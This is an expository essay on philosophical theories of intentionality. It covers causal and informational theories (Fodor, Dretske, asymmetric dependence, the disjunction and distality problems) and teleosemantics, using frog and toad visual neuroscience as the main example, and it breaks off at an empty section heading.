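# Tracking and functional-role theories of intentionality

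## What a theory of aboutness has to explain

Intentionality is the aboutness of mental states. A belief that Pegasus has wings is about Pegasus, and the sight of a cup on a table presents a cup. Memories, regrets, fears and wishes are also about things. Since the late 1970s, many philosophers of mind have tried to explain how a physical thing such as a brain can have states that are about something. The best-known attempts fall into two families: tracking theories, which explain aboutness by links between inner states and things in the world, and functional-role theories, which explain it by how inner states affect one another and behaviour.

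The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano held that mental states point to things other than themselves, that their objects have "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states have intentionality and nothing else does. Readers still disagree about whether "intentional inexistence" means that the object exists inside the mind or that it need not exist at all. Most of the difficulty has come from the possibility that it need not exist. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist, but anyone can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. By 1911 Brentano had remarked that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, and wondered whether aboutness is a relation or only "quasi-relational".

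Yet intentional states have effects in the ordinary world. In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) illustrate how odd this is with the example of Suzy, who goes to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis. Her desire seems to explain the trip because it is about Elvis, even though he is dead.

Intentionality is easily confused with intending and with intensionality, spelled with an "s". Intending to do something is only one intentional state among many, and the belief that Elvis is dead has just as much intentionality as a plan to visit his house. Intensionality is a feature of sentences. Most true sentences stay true when one name for a thing replaces another, but reports of belief may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that she loves Superman. Superman is Clark Kent, yet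 it seems false that she believes she loves Clark Kent. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm tried to define intentional states by the sentences that report them. He proposed that such sentences can become false when one name for a thing replaces another, do not imply that the thing named exists, and do not imply that the reported thought is true. This definition leaves out some intentional states and lets in things that are not mental. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" does imply that Cicero denounced Catiline, though knowledge is surely about something. Statements of natural law can also become false when their terms are swapped, and a law of nature is not a mental state.

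### Content, vehicle and error

A state's content is what it represents. The content of the belief that Elvis is dead determines when the belief is true, and the content of a desire for a martini determines what would fulfil the desire. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with a device that adds. The device enters one physical state and then another, and together these cause it to enter a further state. These physical states are the vehicles, and all the causation occurs among them. Under a suitable mapping from states to numbers, the first two states correspond to 2 and 3 and the last to 5, and these numbers are the contents.

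A mapping by itself does not settle much, because the states that one person maps to numbers another could map to sheep, as Egan observes in *How to Think about Mental Content*. Similarly, words and signposts have derived intentionality, which comes from the people who use or interpret them. The percent sign, for example, stands for percentages because people adopted it for that purpose. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* supports the view that human thoughts have it by noting that people could think about percentages before they had agreed on any sign for them. Daniel Dennett rejects a sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced human intentionality too. Most theorists in both families accept the line and want to explain original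 intentionality.

A state misrepresents when it represents something as so and it is not so. Smoke in a forest means fire in the sense that there would be no smoke without a fire, so smoke cannot mean fire in this sense when there is no fire. People can misrepresent by using the word "fire", since they can say it when nothing is burning. Fred Dretske thought that a system's power to get things right gives it "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get things wrong. Misrepresenting is different from thinking about what does not exist, since the belief that Elvis is dead is correct even though he no longer exists.

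Finally, phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life. There is something it is like for a person to press a hand on a hot grill, but an object such as a sandwich has no experience of lying there. Some philosophers hold that all intentionality derives at least partly from consciousness, a view called "phenomenal intentionality theory". Tracking and functional-role theorists do not use consciousness to explain intentionality.

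### Why aboutness would have to be "something else"

By 1960 intentionality had become awkward for anyone who believed that the world is wholly physical. Chisholm had argued that nobody could define talk of beliefs and desires in terms of behaviour or anything else non-mental, and had concluded that Brentano was right to set the mind apart. W. V. Quine agreed that such definitions were impossible. He thought this forced a choice between physicalism and an independent science of intentional states, and he gave up intentional states to keep physicalism.

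Jerry Fodor held that aboutness is real but not basic. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he argues that physicists' completed list of basic properties may include spin, charm and charge but will not include aboutness, because "intentionality simply doesn't go that deep". He concludes that "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", meaning that it must be identical with, or at least depend on, properties that are neither intentional nor semantic (that is, to do with meaning).

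The dependence Fodor had in mind is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first set without also differing in the second. If intentional properties supervene on physical ones, then for every belief there is some physical condition that guarantees it. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, explains why we need a theory of this and can't simply take it on faith. It is baffling that a certain arrangement of molecules should guarantee the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell. A naturalistic theory of content would make this intelligible by stating, without words like "means" or "refers", a plainly physical condition that we can recognise as enough for the belief. The condition can involve causes, laws of nature and evolutionary histories.

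The word "recognise" matters because a condition can be sufficient for representation without explaining it. Fodor sometimes asked only for sufficient conditions, and Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, replies that these are far too easy to supply. For example, if something is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Maria Callas", then it represents Maria Callas.

Boghossian also doubts the argument's central premise, that every real property must depend on the properties physicists recognise. For moral properties there is at least a partial reason to accept this, since someone who judged two cases differently while admitting no other difference between them would not have grasped what a moral judgement is. Reflection on the concept of belief provides no similar reason. The complaint seems fair, but the project does not need the premise to be certain, because a person who only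 suspects that thoughts depend on physical facts still has reason to ask how. Fodor thought a great deal depended on the answer. If everyday talk of beliefs and desires turned out to describe nothing, he wrote, that would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget distinguish two senses of "naturalistic". Ontological naturalism, the sense used in Fodor's argument, is a commitment to mindless physical things and arrangements of them. Methodological naturalism is a commitment to broadly scientific ways of inquiring, which include taking account of all the evidence. People know a good deal about what their thoughts are about before they have any theory of it, and Mendelovici and Bourget count that knowledge as evidence. A theory that gets this wrong is in trouble even if it satisfies ontological naturalism.

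### Two ways to fix the target

Philosophers disagree about where this prior knowledge comes from. Some say it comes from introspection. A person looks at a table and notices that the experience presents a blue cup, or judges that Santa Claus is jolly and notices what the judgement is about. Stratman's (2021) *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, a review of Mendelovici's 2018 book of the same name, discusses a definition of this kind. Mendelovici defines intentionality as the feature that people notice in themselves in clear cases and feel tempted to describe with words such as "about" or "of". Because this definition identifies the feature by pointing to examples, it leaves open what the feature consists in and whether states that nobody can introspect also have it.

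Others start from the explanation of behaviour. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that beliefs and desires are unobservable states posited by folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to predict and explain one another's behaviour. On this approach, aboutness is the property of Suzy's desire that makes it the right thing to cite in explaining why she went to Graceland. Fodor took this approach and added that cognitive scientists rely on the same property in their explanations.

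In ordinary cases, starting from introspection and starting from behaviour lead to the same answer. When a rider thinks of a horse, introspection finds a thought about a horse, and only such a thought would explain why the rider fetches a saddle. The two approaches give different answers in cases like one of Stratman's, in which a parent believes that a child needs collecting from school at three o'clock. For most of the day the parent isn't thinking about this, but the belief still shapes what the parent does. Anyone who starts from behaviour will regard the belief as a clear example of an intentional state. Mendelovici, who starts from introspection, denies that it is genuinely intentional except when it comes to mind. Stratman worries that the dispute may be merely verbal, and that Mendelovici's definition unfairly favours surprising conclusions.

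Colour is another example. Someone who trusts introspection will treat the way blue looks as a fact about what the experience represents, and will reject a theory that leaves it out. Someone interested in behaviour may ask only whether the experience helps a person pick out blue cups. The two approaches differ even more over animals and computer programs. Nobody can introspect for them, so a philosopher who begins with introspection must first work out what human aboutness is and then look for the same thing in the animal or program. If aboutness is whatever explains behaviour, successfully explaining what the animal or program does in those terms is already some evidence that it has aboutness.

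Stich is suspicious of how much weight philosophers put on everyday judgements of either sort. Psychologists have found that many people have a tacit physics closer to medieval impetus theory than to Newton's, and folk psychology might be just as wrong. Philosophers also commonly test a definition of content by looking for counterexamples, as though the everyday concept had necessary and sufficient conditions. Stich wrote in 1992 that no commonsense concept anyone had studied had turned out to have them. Everyday judgements still have some value, but these doubts are a reason to rely more on plain cases, such as the rider's, than on exotic ones, and to be more confident of a judgement when introspection and the explanation of behaviour both support it.

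### The two families

Tracking theories hold that causal, informational or historical links between a state and things in the environment fix the state's content. The needle of a fuel gauge, for example, varies in a lawlike way with the amount of fuel in the tank, and so carries information about the fuel. A state of the visual system might carry information about cups in the same way. Dretske, Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander all developed tracking theories, but they disagree about which link matters. Fodor appeals to a pattern of causes. Millikan appeals to biological function, which is the effect for which natural selection kept a trait, as pumping blood is for hearts. Tracking theories that rely on functions are called teleosemantics. Mendelovici and Bourget explain that part of the appeal of tracking theories came from Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke, who argued that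 words and concepts refer to outside things through causal connections with them. Putnam's Twin Earth story is one of these arguments.

Functional-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, hold that a state's relations to other states, sensory input and behaviour determine its content. Roughly, a thought is about horses because it tends to follow the sight of a horse, because it leads to the thought that an animal is nearby, and because, together with a wish to ride, it leads to fetching a saddle. Similarly, a chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves, not because of its material or shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) names Ned Block and Gilbert Harman among the main proponents. Proponents can differ over how far a role extends. A short-arm role includes only the system's inner states and the signals going in and out, while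 a long-arm role also includes things in the world, such as the horse.

### Four tests

Egan lists constraints that philosophers widely accept on accounts of content in cognitive neuroscience. The account should yield determinate contents, allow for misrepresentation, use naturalistic terms, and fit the way scientists actually assign contents. For the wider question of what makes any state about anything, four related questions do the work:

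- Does the theory assign the right content?
- Does it assign a determinate content, or does it leave several equally well supported?
- Does it allow the state to be in error?
- Are its ingredients enough for aboutness at all?

Egan notes that error depends on determinate content. If nothing settles whether a thought means "cup" or "cup or bowl", then nothing settles whether a person who applies it to a bowl has made a mistake. A theory could also assign content that is determinate but wrong, for example by holding that every thought about cups is about patterns of light on the retina. Stratman reports that Mendelovici regards wrong contents as only a symptom of a deeper problem with a theory's ingredients, and holds that neither tracking nor functional role is the kind of thing that could make a state about anything.

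The older theory of Locke and Hume, that ideas are about things by being images that resemble them, shows how the tests work. An image of Gandhi also resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi, so the theory assigns the wrong content to a thought about Gandhi alone. It also can't count mistaking a lookalike for Gandhi as an error, because the image would represent the lookalike too. Resemblance also leaves content indeterminate. In Wittgenstein's example, a picture of a man walking up a hill is equally a picture of a man walking backwards down it. Finally, resemblance is not enough for aboutness because it is symmetric. A sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter is not a picture of anything.

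## A cow mistaken for a horse, and the causal theories of content

On a dark night, someone sees a cow across a field and thinks there is a horse there. The thought is false, and any theory of content has to allow for that, which is surprisingly hard for the simplest tracking theory.

Philosophers write HORSE, in capitals, for the concept a person uses to think about horses, and they take this concept to be a physical state or symbol in the brain. According to the crude causal theory, a concept represents whatever reliably causes it. Horses reliably cause HORSE, so HORSE represents horses. Mendelovici and Bourget note that nobody holds this theory and that it serves as a foil for better ones. But it can distinguish between lookalikes, which the resemblance theory could not. Fodor pointed out in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that however alike two tigers are, only one of them caused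 a given set of prints.

In the field, however, the cow caused the thought. If HORSE represents whatever reliably causes it, and cows on dark nights reliably cause it, then HORSE represents horses or cows on dark nights, and the thought was true. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory replaces the content "horse" with the disjunction "horse or cow". Some concepts may really be disjunctive, such as one that someone applies to mice and rats alike, but the crude theory can't distinguish a person with such a concept from a person who makes mistakes.

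Suppose that a hundred animals have triggered HORSE in a person, 95 of them horses and 5 of them cows. When the person has a HORSE thought, the probability that a horse is there is 0.95, and the probability that a horse or a cow is there is 1. If a concept means whatever correlates best with it, then HORSE means "horse or cow". Improving the person's eyesight hardly helps, because even one cow among the triggers makes the disjunction more probable than "horse" alone. Replying that cows are unreliable causes of HORSE doesn't help either. Cummins observes in *Covariance II* that anyone can make the route from the wrong animal to the concept reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail.

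Some of the unwanted causes involve no mistake. A saddle can bring horses to mind, and so can a question about what won the race. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows. A causal theorist therefore has to say, in naturalistic terms, which of the things that trigger a concept fix its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal has won general agreement.

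### Information and the learning period

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from a very strict standard. As Dretske restated it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F when:

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if, given the reading, it is certain that some is left. By this standard, the HORSE thoughts in the example carry the information that a horse or a cow is present, but not that a horse is present, since a probability of 0.95 is not enough.

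Dretske had reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a horse (at 0.91) and the information that it is brown (at 0.91) without carrying the information that it is a brown horse, because the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies, even if each copy carried the information in the one before it. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that the ball is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. A natural objection is that no real signal ever reaches 1. Dretske answered that people always hold some background conditions fixed when they work out what a signal indicates. The spring in a voltmeter could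 go slack, but someone reading the voltmeter assumes that it hasn't.

Information in this sense can't be false, but beliefs can, so Dretske appealed to learning to get from information to belief. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's guesses until some structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. From then on, the structure has that content. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the belief is false, because the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds. Likewise, someone who learned the concept HORSE from horses makes a mistake when a cow later triggers it.

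Fodor called this proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that people don't stop learning a concept at a particular moment and begin to use it in earnest. If some concepts are innate, they have no learning period, so the proposal can't explain how anyone misapplies them. His main objection is that the proposal doesn't exclude cows from what HORSE means. Suppose that the learner met forty horses and no cows during training, and that a cow triggered HORSE on the night after training ended. A cow seen in the same way on the night before would have triggered it too. The learner had therefore acquired a tendency to respond to horses or to cows seen in the dark, and it was luck that no cow turned up during training.

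Dretske's own account of information makes it difficult for him to ignore the cow that never appeared and go by the actual record of forty horses out of forty. He argued that if two telephones happen always to ring at the same time, neither carries information about the other, because information requires a lawful connection. The absence of cows from the training looks like the same sort of accident. Fodor considers the reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner if a cow had appeared. But then the content of HORSE depends on what the teacher intended the learner to learn, and the teacher's intentions are among the states the theory was supposed to explain. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever doing it perfectly, so there may be no learning period in which the probability is 1.

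Jesse Prinz tried to replace the learning period with a single event. On his theory, a concept represents the kind of thing that first caused it, as long as that kind would also cause it in similar possible circumstances. In *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), Artiga imagines someone who formed a concept on seeing a caiman and then applied it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. Prinz's theory seems to imply that this person was wrong about every crocodile. It is more natural to think that the concept came to represent crocodiles at some point, even though a caiman first caused it.

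A better reply for Dretske is that teachers take care to show things clearly, and in good light a cow would not have triggered HORSE even during training. This suggests a more general theory, on which a concept represents whatever triggers it in normal conditions. But a saddle can trigger HORSE even in good light, by reminding people of horses. Fodor also noticed that even if HORSE represents only horses when the light is good, it might represent horses or cows when the light is bad.

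It is also unclear what makes conditions normal. People know which conditions are normal for a thermometer because they know what a thermometer is for. Fodor contrasts this with a coin in his pocket, whose width varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. Nothing determines which of these the width represents and which is a background condition. If brain states are also "for" something, because evolution or learning selected them to do it, they may be more like the thermometer than the coin. Theories based on biological function start from this idea.

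### Asymmetric dependence

By 1987 Fodor was trying to do without normal conditions. His new idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but correct uses do not depend on mistakes. Cows trigger HORSE only because horses do, whereas horses would go on triggering HORSE even if cows stopped. In the formulation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applied to this case, HORSE means horse if:

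1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
2. If anything other than a horse causes HORSE, its doing so depends on horses' causing HORSE, and horses' causing HORSE does not depend on it.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food.

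One connection depends on another if breaking the second would break the first. Cummins tests the theory by tracing the causal chain for mice and shrews, and the same chain applies to horses and cows. A horse produces a horsey look, which is a state of the visual system, and that look triggers HORSE. A cow in the dark produces the same look, which triggers HORSE in the same way.

If the person learns to recognise cows at night, cows stop producing the horsey look and so stop triggering HORSE, while horses trigger it just as before. But if the horsey look stops triggering HORSE, horses and cows both lose their connection to the concept. The cow connection therefore depends on the horse connection but not the other way round, so HORSE means horse. The same reasoning applies to the saddle in the shop window, which brings HORSE to mind only because horses do.

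Cummins objects that this result comes from breaking the two chains in different places. Each chain has two links, one from the animal to the look and one from the look to the concept:

| Where the break occurs | Do horses still trigger HORSE? | Do cows still trigger HORSE? |
|---|---|---|
| Cows stop producing the look | Yes | No |
| Horses stop producing the look, perhaps because a disease disfigures them | No | Yes |
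| The look stops triggering HORSE | No | No |

Neither connection depends on the other if both chains break between the animal and the look, and each depends on the other if both break between the look and the concept. The cow's connection depends on the horse's, and not the reverse, only if the cow's chain breaks before the look and the horse's breaks after it. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against choosing the breaks this way, but he finds it hard to believe that such a contrived pair of conditions explains why a thought is about mice.

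Fodor had a rule for choosing between breaks, which Boghossian quotes. It ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, by how similar they are to the actual world. There must be a world in which horses trigger HORSE and nothing else does, and it must be closer to ours than any world in which other things trigger HORSE and horses don't. A world in which one person learns to recognise cows at night is quite close to ours, and closer than one in which disease has disfigured every horse. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the choice of breaks is arbitrary, at least for horses and cows.

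Fodor's account works less well when people can't learn to tell two things apart. Cummins suggests that learning about shrews might make people unsure whenever they see a shrew or a mouse, and compares this with doctors who understand the difference between two diseases but still confuse them in patients. Whatever stops shrews from triggering MOUSE will then stop mice too, so the dependence is mutual. Yet a doctor can surely think about one disease in particular. The same problem arises for jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Before chemists could distinguish them, anything that prevented one from triggering JADE would have prevented the other. Fodor's conditions therefore fail for jadeite and for nephrite, and by similar reasoning they fail for jade in general.

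Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different problem. A surgeon could trigger HORSE with an electrode, even if horses had no effect on the patient's brain. The electrode's connection to HORSE does not depend on the connection between horses and HORSE, so the second condition fails. Fodor offers only sufficient conditions for meaning, so he need not conclude that the patient's concept means nothing. But the patient still knows what horses are, and Fodor's theory no longer explains why the concept means horse.

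The theory may also be circular. It has to explain why cows trigger HORSE only because horses do. The obvious explanation is that the person takes the cow for a horse, but this assumes that HORSE already means horse. Artiga makes this complaint about both Prinz and Fodor. Fodor can give part of an answer without mentioning meaning, because the horsey look explains why the connections from cows and horses to HORSE can fail together. But it does not explain why the connection from horses is the basic one, which the theory also needs.

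### The horse and the retina

The cow is an alternative cause at the same distance as the horse, but there are also causes between the horse and the thought. Light from the horse makes a pattern on the retina, the pattern sets off activity in the visual system, and that activity triggers HORSE. A causal theory must explain why the thought is about the horse rather than the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem, or distance problem. An eye doctor's thought may be about a pattern on a retina, but a rider's thought about a horse is not.

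Fodor's asymmetric dependence conditions seem at first to imply that HORSE means a retinal pattern rather than horses. Suppose, for simplicity, that horses always trigger HORSE by means of one retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering HORSE, horses would stop triggering it too. But if horses came to look different, they would stop triggering HORSE, while the old pattern, whenever it occurred, would still trigger HORSE. So the connection between horses and HORSE depends on the connection between the pattern and HORSE, and not the other way round.

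Fodor replied that there is no such pattern. Someone might think of a horse because of a glimpse, a whiff of the stable or the sound of hooves. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause the thought, including a note pinned to a door. The list of patterns is therefore open-ended, and Fodor denied that a simple concept could have an open-ended list as its content. Boghossian doubts this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument, and interprets the theory as covering only causes outside the body.

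The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Fodor's reply may not be enough. If one pattern stopped triggering HORSE, horses could still trigger it through others, so the connection between horses and HORSE does not depend on any one pattern. But if horses changed their look, sound and smell, each of the old patterns would still trigger HORSE, so the patterns' connections to HORSE do not depend on the horses' connection either. There is then no basic connection on which all the others depend, and the theory cannot explain the content of HORSE. Fodor's reply rules out retinal patterns as that content but does not establish that the content is horses. Excluding causes inside the body would give the right answer, but the theory would need a separate reason for excluding them.

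### Solving both problems with probabilities

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines many theories that use only the probabilities of causes and thoughts, and so might avoid these puzzles about broken connections. The paper's result is easiest to see by adding some detail to the hundred HORSE thoughts. Suppose the person came across 125 horses, of which 95 triggered HORSE, and 375 cows, of which 5 did. Some of the horses were too far away to recognise. Suppose also that one retinal pattern occurred on exactly the hundred occasions when the person had a HORSE thought.

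| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given a HORSE thought | Probability of a HORSE thought, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Cow | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Horse or cow | 1 | 0.20 |
| The retinal pattern | 1 | 1 |

A theory that picks the highest number in the middle column ranks "horse or cow" above "horse". Using the last column instead reverses that ranking, because the disjunction includes hundreds of cows that triggered nothing. Turning the probability round therefore solves the disjunction problem here, but it makes the distance problem worse, since the retinal pattern has the highest number of all.

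Different figures would not save the horse. If horses affect the thought only by way of the pattern, then:

P(HORSE | horse) = P(HORSE | pattern) × P(pattern | horse) + P(HORSE | no pattern) × P(no pattern | horse)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(HORSE | pattern) and P(HORSE | no pattern). An average can't be higher than the larger of the two, which is P(HORSE | pattern). So on this measure the horse can never score higher than the pattern.

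The scores in the middle column might help with the distance problem. If a horsey look caused 60 of the thoughts and the sound of hooves caused the other 40, "horse", at 0.95, would score higher than either. But "horsey look or sound of hooves" would score 1, and "horse or cow" would still score higher than "horse".

Roche and Sober start with eight theories. Each uses either the probability of the cause given the thought or the probability of the thought given the cause. It requires that this probability be 1, be higher than it would otherwise have been, be higher than any rival's, or increase by more than any rival's. Two of the eight theories are equivalent. Only the theory that picks the most probable cause given the thought can solve the distance problem, and it can't solve the disjunction problem. Most of the others can solve the disjunction problem but not the distance problem. Roche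 and Sober then combine the theories with "and" and "or" to make 240 more, and prove that none of these solves both problems either.

They did find one theory that solves both, by comparing the squares of the probabilities. But they see no reason to square them rather than cube them, and the theory fails when both causes make the thought more likely, as horses and horse-like shapes in the dark normally do. Their tests are also lenient, because a theory passes if it gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic. In the table, "cow" does much worse than "horse" in the last column, but "cow standing side-on in the dark" might trigger HORSE every time and do better than "horse".

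Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) uses the probability in the last column, but allows only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, as candidates for a concept's meaning. This rules out cows-standing-side-on-in-the-dark, horses-or-cows and, plausibly, retinal patterns, so HORSE means horse. The result depends mostly on this restriction, which also prevents the theory from applying to concepts like SADDLE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem with the example of a child who has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has seldom seen a pig. The question may trigger PIG more reliably than pigs do. If questions count as a natural kind, PIG would then mean the question.

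Roche and Sober's result makes it unlikely that content is simply a matter of how well thoughts and causes correlate. They do not think that it refutes causal theories, or even that it rules out every theory based on probabilities. It does not apply to theories with other ingredients, such as a learning period, a function or Fodor's dependence between laws, but those theories must then rely on the added ingredient to explain why a thought has the content it does.

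### Unicorns, Vulcan and addition

Horses exist and can cause thoughts, but unicorns don't exist and so can't cause any. Neither can Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. A picture can resemble a merely possible thing, as Fodor remarks, but such a thing can't cause anything.

One reply is that content depends on laws rather than actual causes. There might be a law that unicorns cause UNICORN, just as there can be a law about what would happen at a temperature nothing has ever reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not help with Vulcan, because laws connect properties, and Vulcan would have been an individual. Another reply is that these concepts have parts. UNICORN might consist of HORSE, HORN and a concept of having, each of which has ordinary causes. VULCAN might consist of concepts like PLANET, SUN and MERCURY.

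The second reply seems right for many empty concepts, but Fodor came to need it for all of them because of a problem about lookalikes. Boghossian imagines ABC, a substance different from water that humans could tell apart from it only where no human could survive, such as inside a black hole. ABC would trigger WATER whenever water would, so asymmetric dependence can't exclude it. Fodor therefore required that a concept's object have actually caused the concept at some time. If all the ABC is on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to think of water, so the requirement excludes it.

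The requirement also means that no simple concept can be empty. Boghossian sees no argument for that, and he doesn't think the requirement solves the original problem either. If there are traces of ABC in lakes and rivers, then ABC has caused some WATER thoughts, and Fodor's theory counts it as water. Most people would regard it as an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold.

Mathematical and logical concepts are even harder for a causal theory to explain. Addition is an abstract function and doesn't cause anything, so it can't cause PLUS. The same is true of negation and NOT. Causal theorists generally accept this and say that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. Perhaps PLUS and NOT get their content from the rules by which people reason with them, as functional-role theorists hold. Todd Buras argued that thoughts that refer to themselves, such as "This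 thought is realized in brain tissue", are also a problem for causal theories, because nothing causes itself.

Treating abstract objects as a special case is reasonable, because there is an independent reason to think that they have no effects. Making an exception for unicorns is less reasonable, because they would be ordinary animals if they existed. Even the exception for abstract objects limits how much a causal theory can explain. The thought that there is not a horse in the field, or that there are two horses and then three, has some parts that horses and fields can cause and others that nothing can cause. A causal theory could at most explain what HORSE and FIELD contribute to the thought.

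## The frog that snaps at pellets, and content from biological function

Causal theories left it unclear what makes some conditions normal for a brain state and others not. Teleosemantic theories try to explain this by natural selection and learning, and philosophers have tested them mostly on the example of a frog that flicks out its tongue at passing flies and also at small pellets. Whether the frog is making a mistake about the pellet depends on what the brain state that triggers the tongue-flick represents, and the main theories disagree about that.

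### What frogs and toads respond to

A frog will starve if the food around it doesn't move. It leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) examined how much of this selectivity begins in the eye. They laid a frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and moved objects across the inner surface with a magnet held on the outside. They used electrodes to record the firing of optic nerve fibres and of those fibres' endings in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain.

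Nearly all the fibres belonged to four groups. Some fire when a sharp edge is in view, others when an edge moves, and others when the light dims. The remaining group, the "convexity detectors", fire when a small dark object with a curved edge enters their patch of the visual field, and they keep firing if it stops there. When the experimenters moved a dark square 8 degrees wide through a patch about 7 degrees wide, the fibre fired if a corner entered first but not if a straight edge did. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. They fired when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to it, even when the whole picture moved.

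Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The experiment does not fully support the name, because the frogs lay still throughout, so the recordings could not show which fibres make a frog snap. Experiments on toads came closer to finding the state that causes snapping. Ewert (1974) reported that a single small moving square is barely enough to make a toad respond, whereas a toad treats a horizontal row of such squares as prey when the row moves along the same path.

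Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, showed twenty toads black stripes moving against a white background. The stripes were 2.5 millimetres wide and up to ten times as long. Some lay along the direction of movement, like a crawling worm, and others across it. The toads turned towards the lengthwise stripes more often than towards the crosswise ones, and the longer a crosswise stripe was, the less often they turned. The researchers then compared this behaviour with recordings from six types of cell. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a cell's firing rose and fell with the length of the stripe exactly as the toads' turning did.

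| Type of cell | Location | Correlation with turning, lengthwise stripes | Correlation with turning, crosswise stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Pretectal thalamus | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six cell types match the behaviour for lengthwise stripes, so only crosswise stripes distinguish them. T5(2) cells, in the tectum, match best, although even they do not respond only to worm-like things.

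A correlation does not show that the cells cause the toad's behaviour, but later experiments described in Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* come closer to showing this. In freely moving toads, a T5(2) cell fired rapidly when a stripe moved lengthwise, and the toad then turned towards the stripe. When the same stripe moved crosswise, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed motionless. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near these cells makes a toad turn or snap even when there is nothing to catch. The cells are selective because a neighbouring area, the pretectal thalamus, inhibits the tectum. After damage to that area, the cells respond strongly to both kinds of stripe and the toad treats every moving object as prey.

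This identifies a plausible vehicle for the representation that philosophers ask about, but it doesn't settle the representation's content. Ewert calls the T5(2) cells prey detectors, but he defines the prey category by what toads turn towards, which depends on an object's length along and across its path. A strip of cardboard can fit that category perfectly, so the scientists' use of the word "prey" doesn't show that the cells represent food.

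### Functions and mistakes

The heart's selected function is to pump blood, while the thumping noise it makes is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Neander's 1991 definition, on which a body part's function is whatever parts of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from limbs that evolved for flying, but flying is no longer the flippers' function. Many also hold that learning can create functions, when an animal keeps a response because of the rewards it has brought.

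Since functions depend on history, a part can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can say the gland is malfunctioning. Teleosemantic theories explain error in a similar way. Suppose a mechanism in the frog has the function of producing a certain state when a fly is present. If a pellet triggers the state, the mechanism has produced it in the wrong circumstances, and the state misrepresents the pellet as a fly. The crude causal theory could not allow for this kind of error. The circumstances are wrong only in the sense that they differ from those in which the mechanism helped the frog's ancestors, which does not imply that the frog ought to have done otherwise.

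Pellets never nourished the frog's ancestors, so the frog's evolutionary history does not support a content such as "fly or pellet". However, those ancestors caught flies by responding to small dark moving things, and a pellet is one of those. If the frog's perceptual state represents small dark moving things, it represents the pellet correctly. A theory of content must therefore explain which part of the history determines what the state represents.

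### What the frog's state represents

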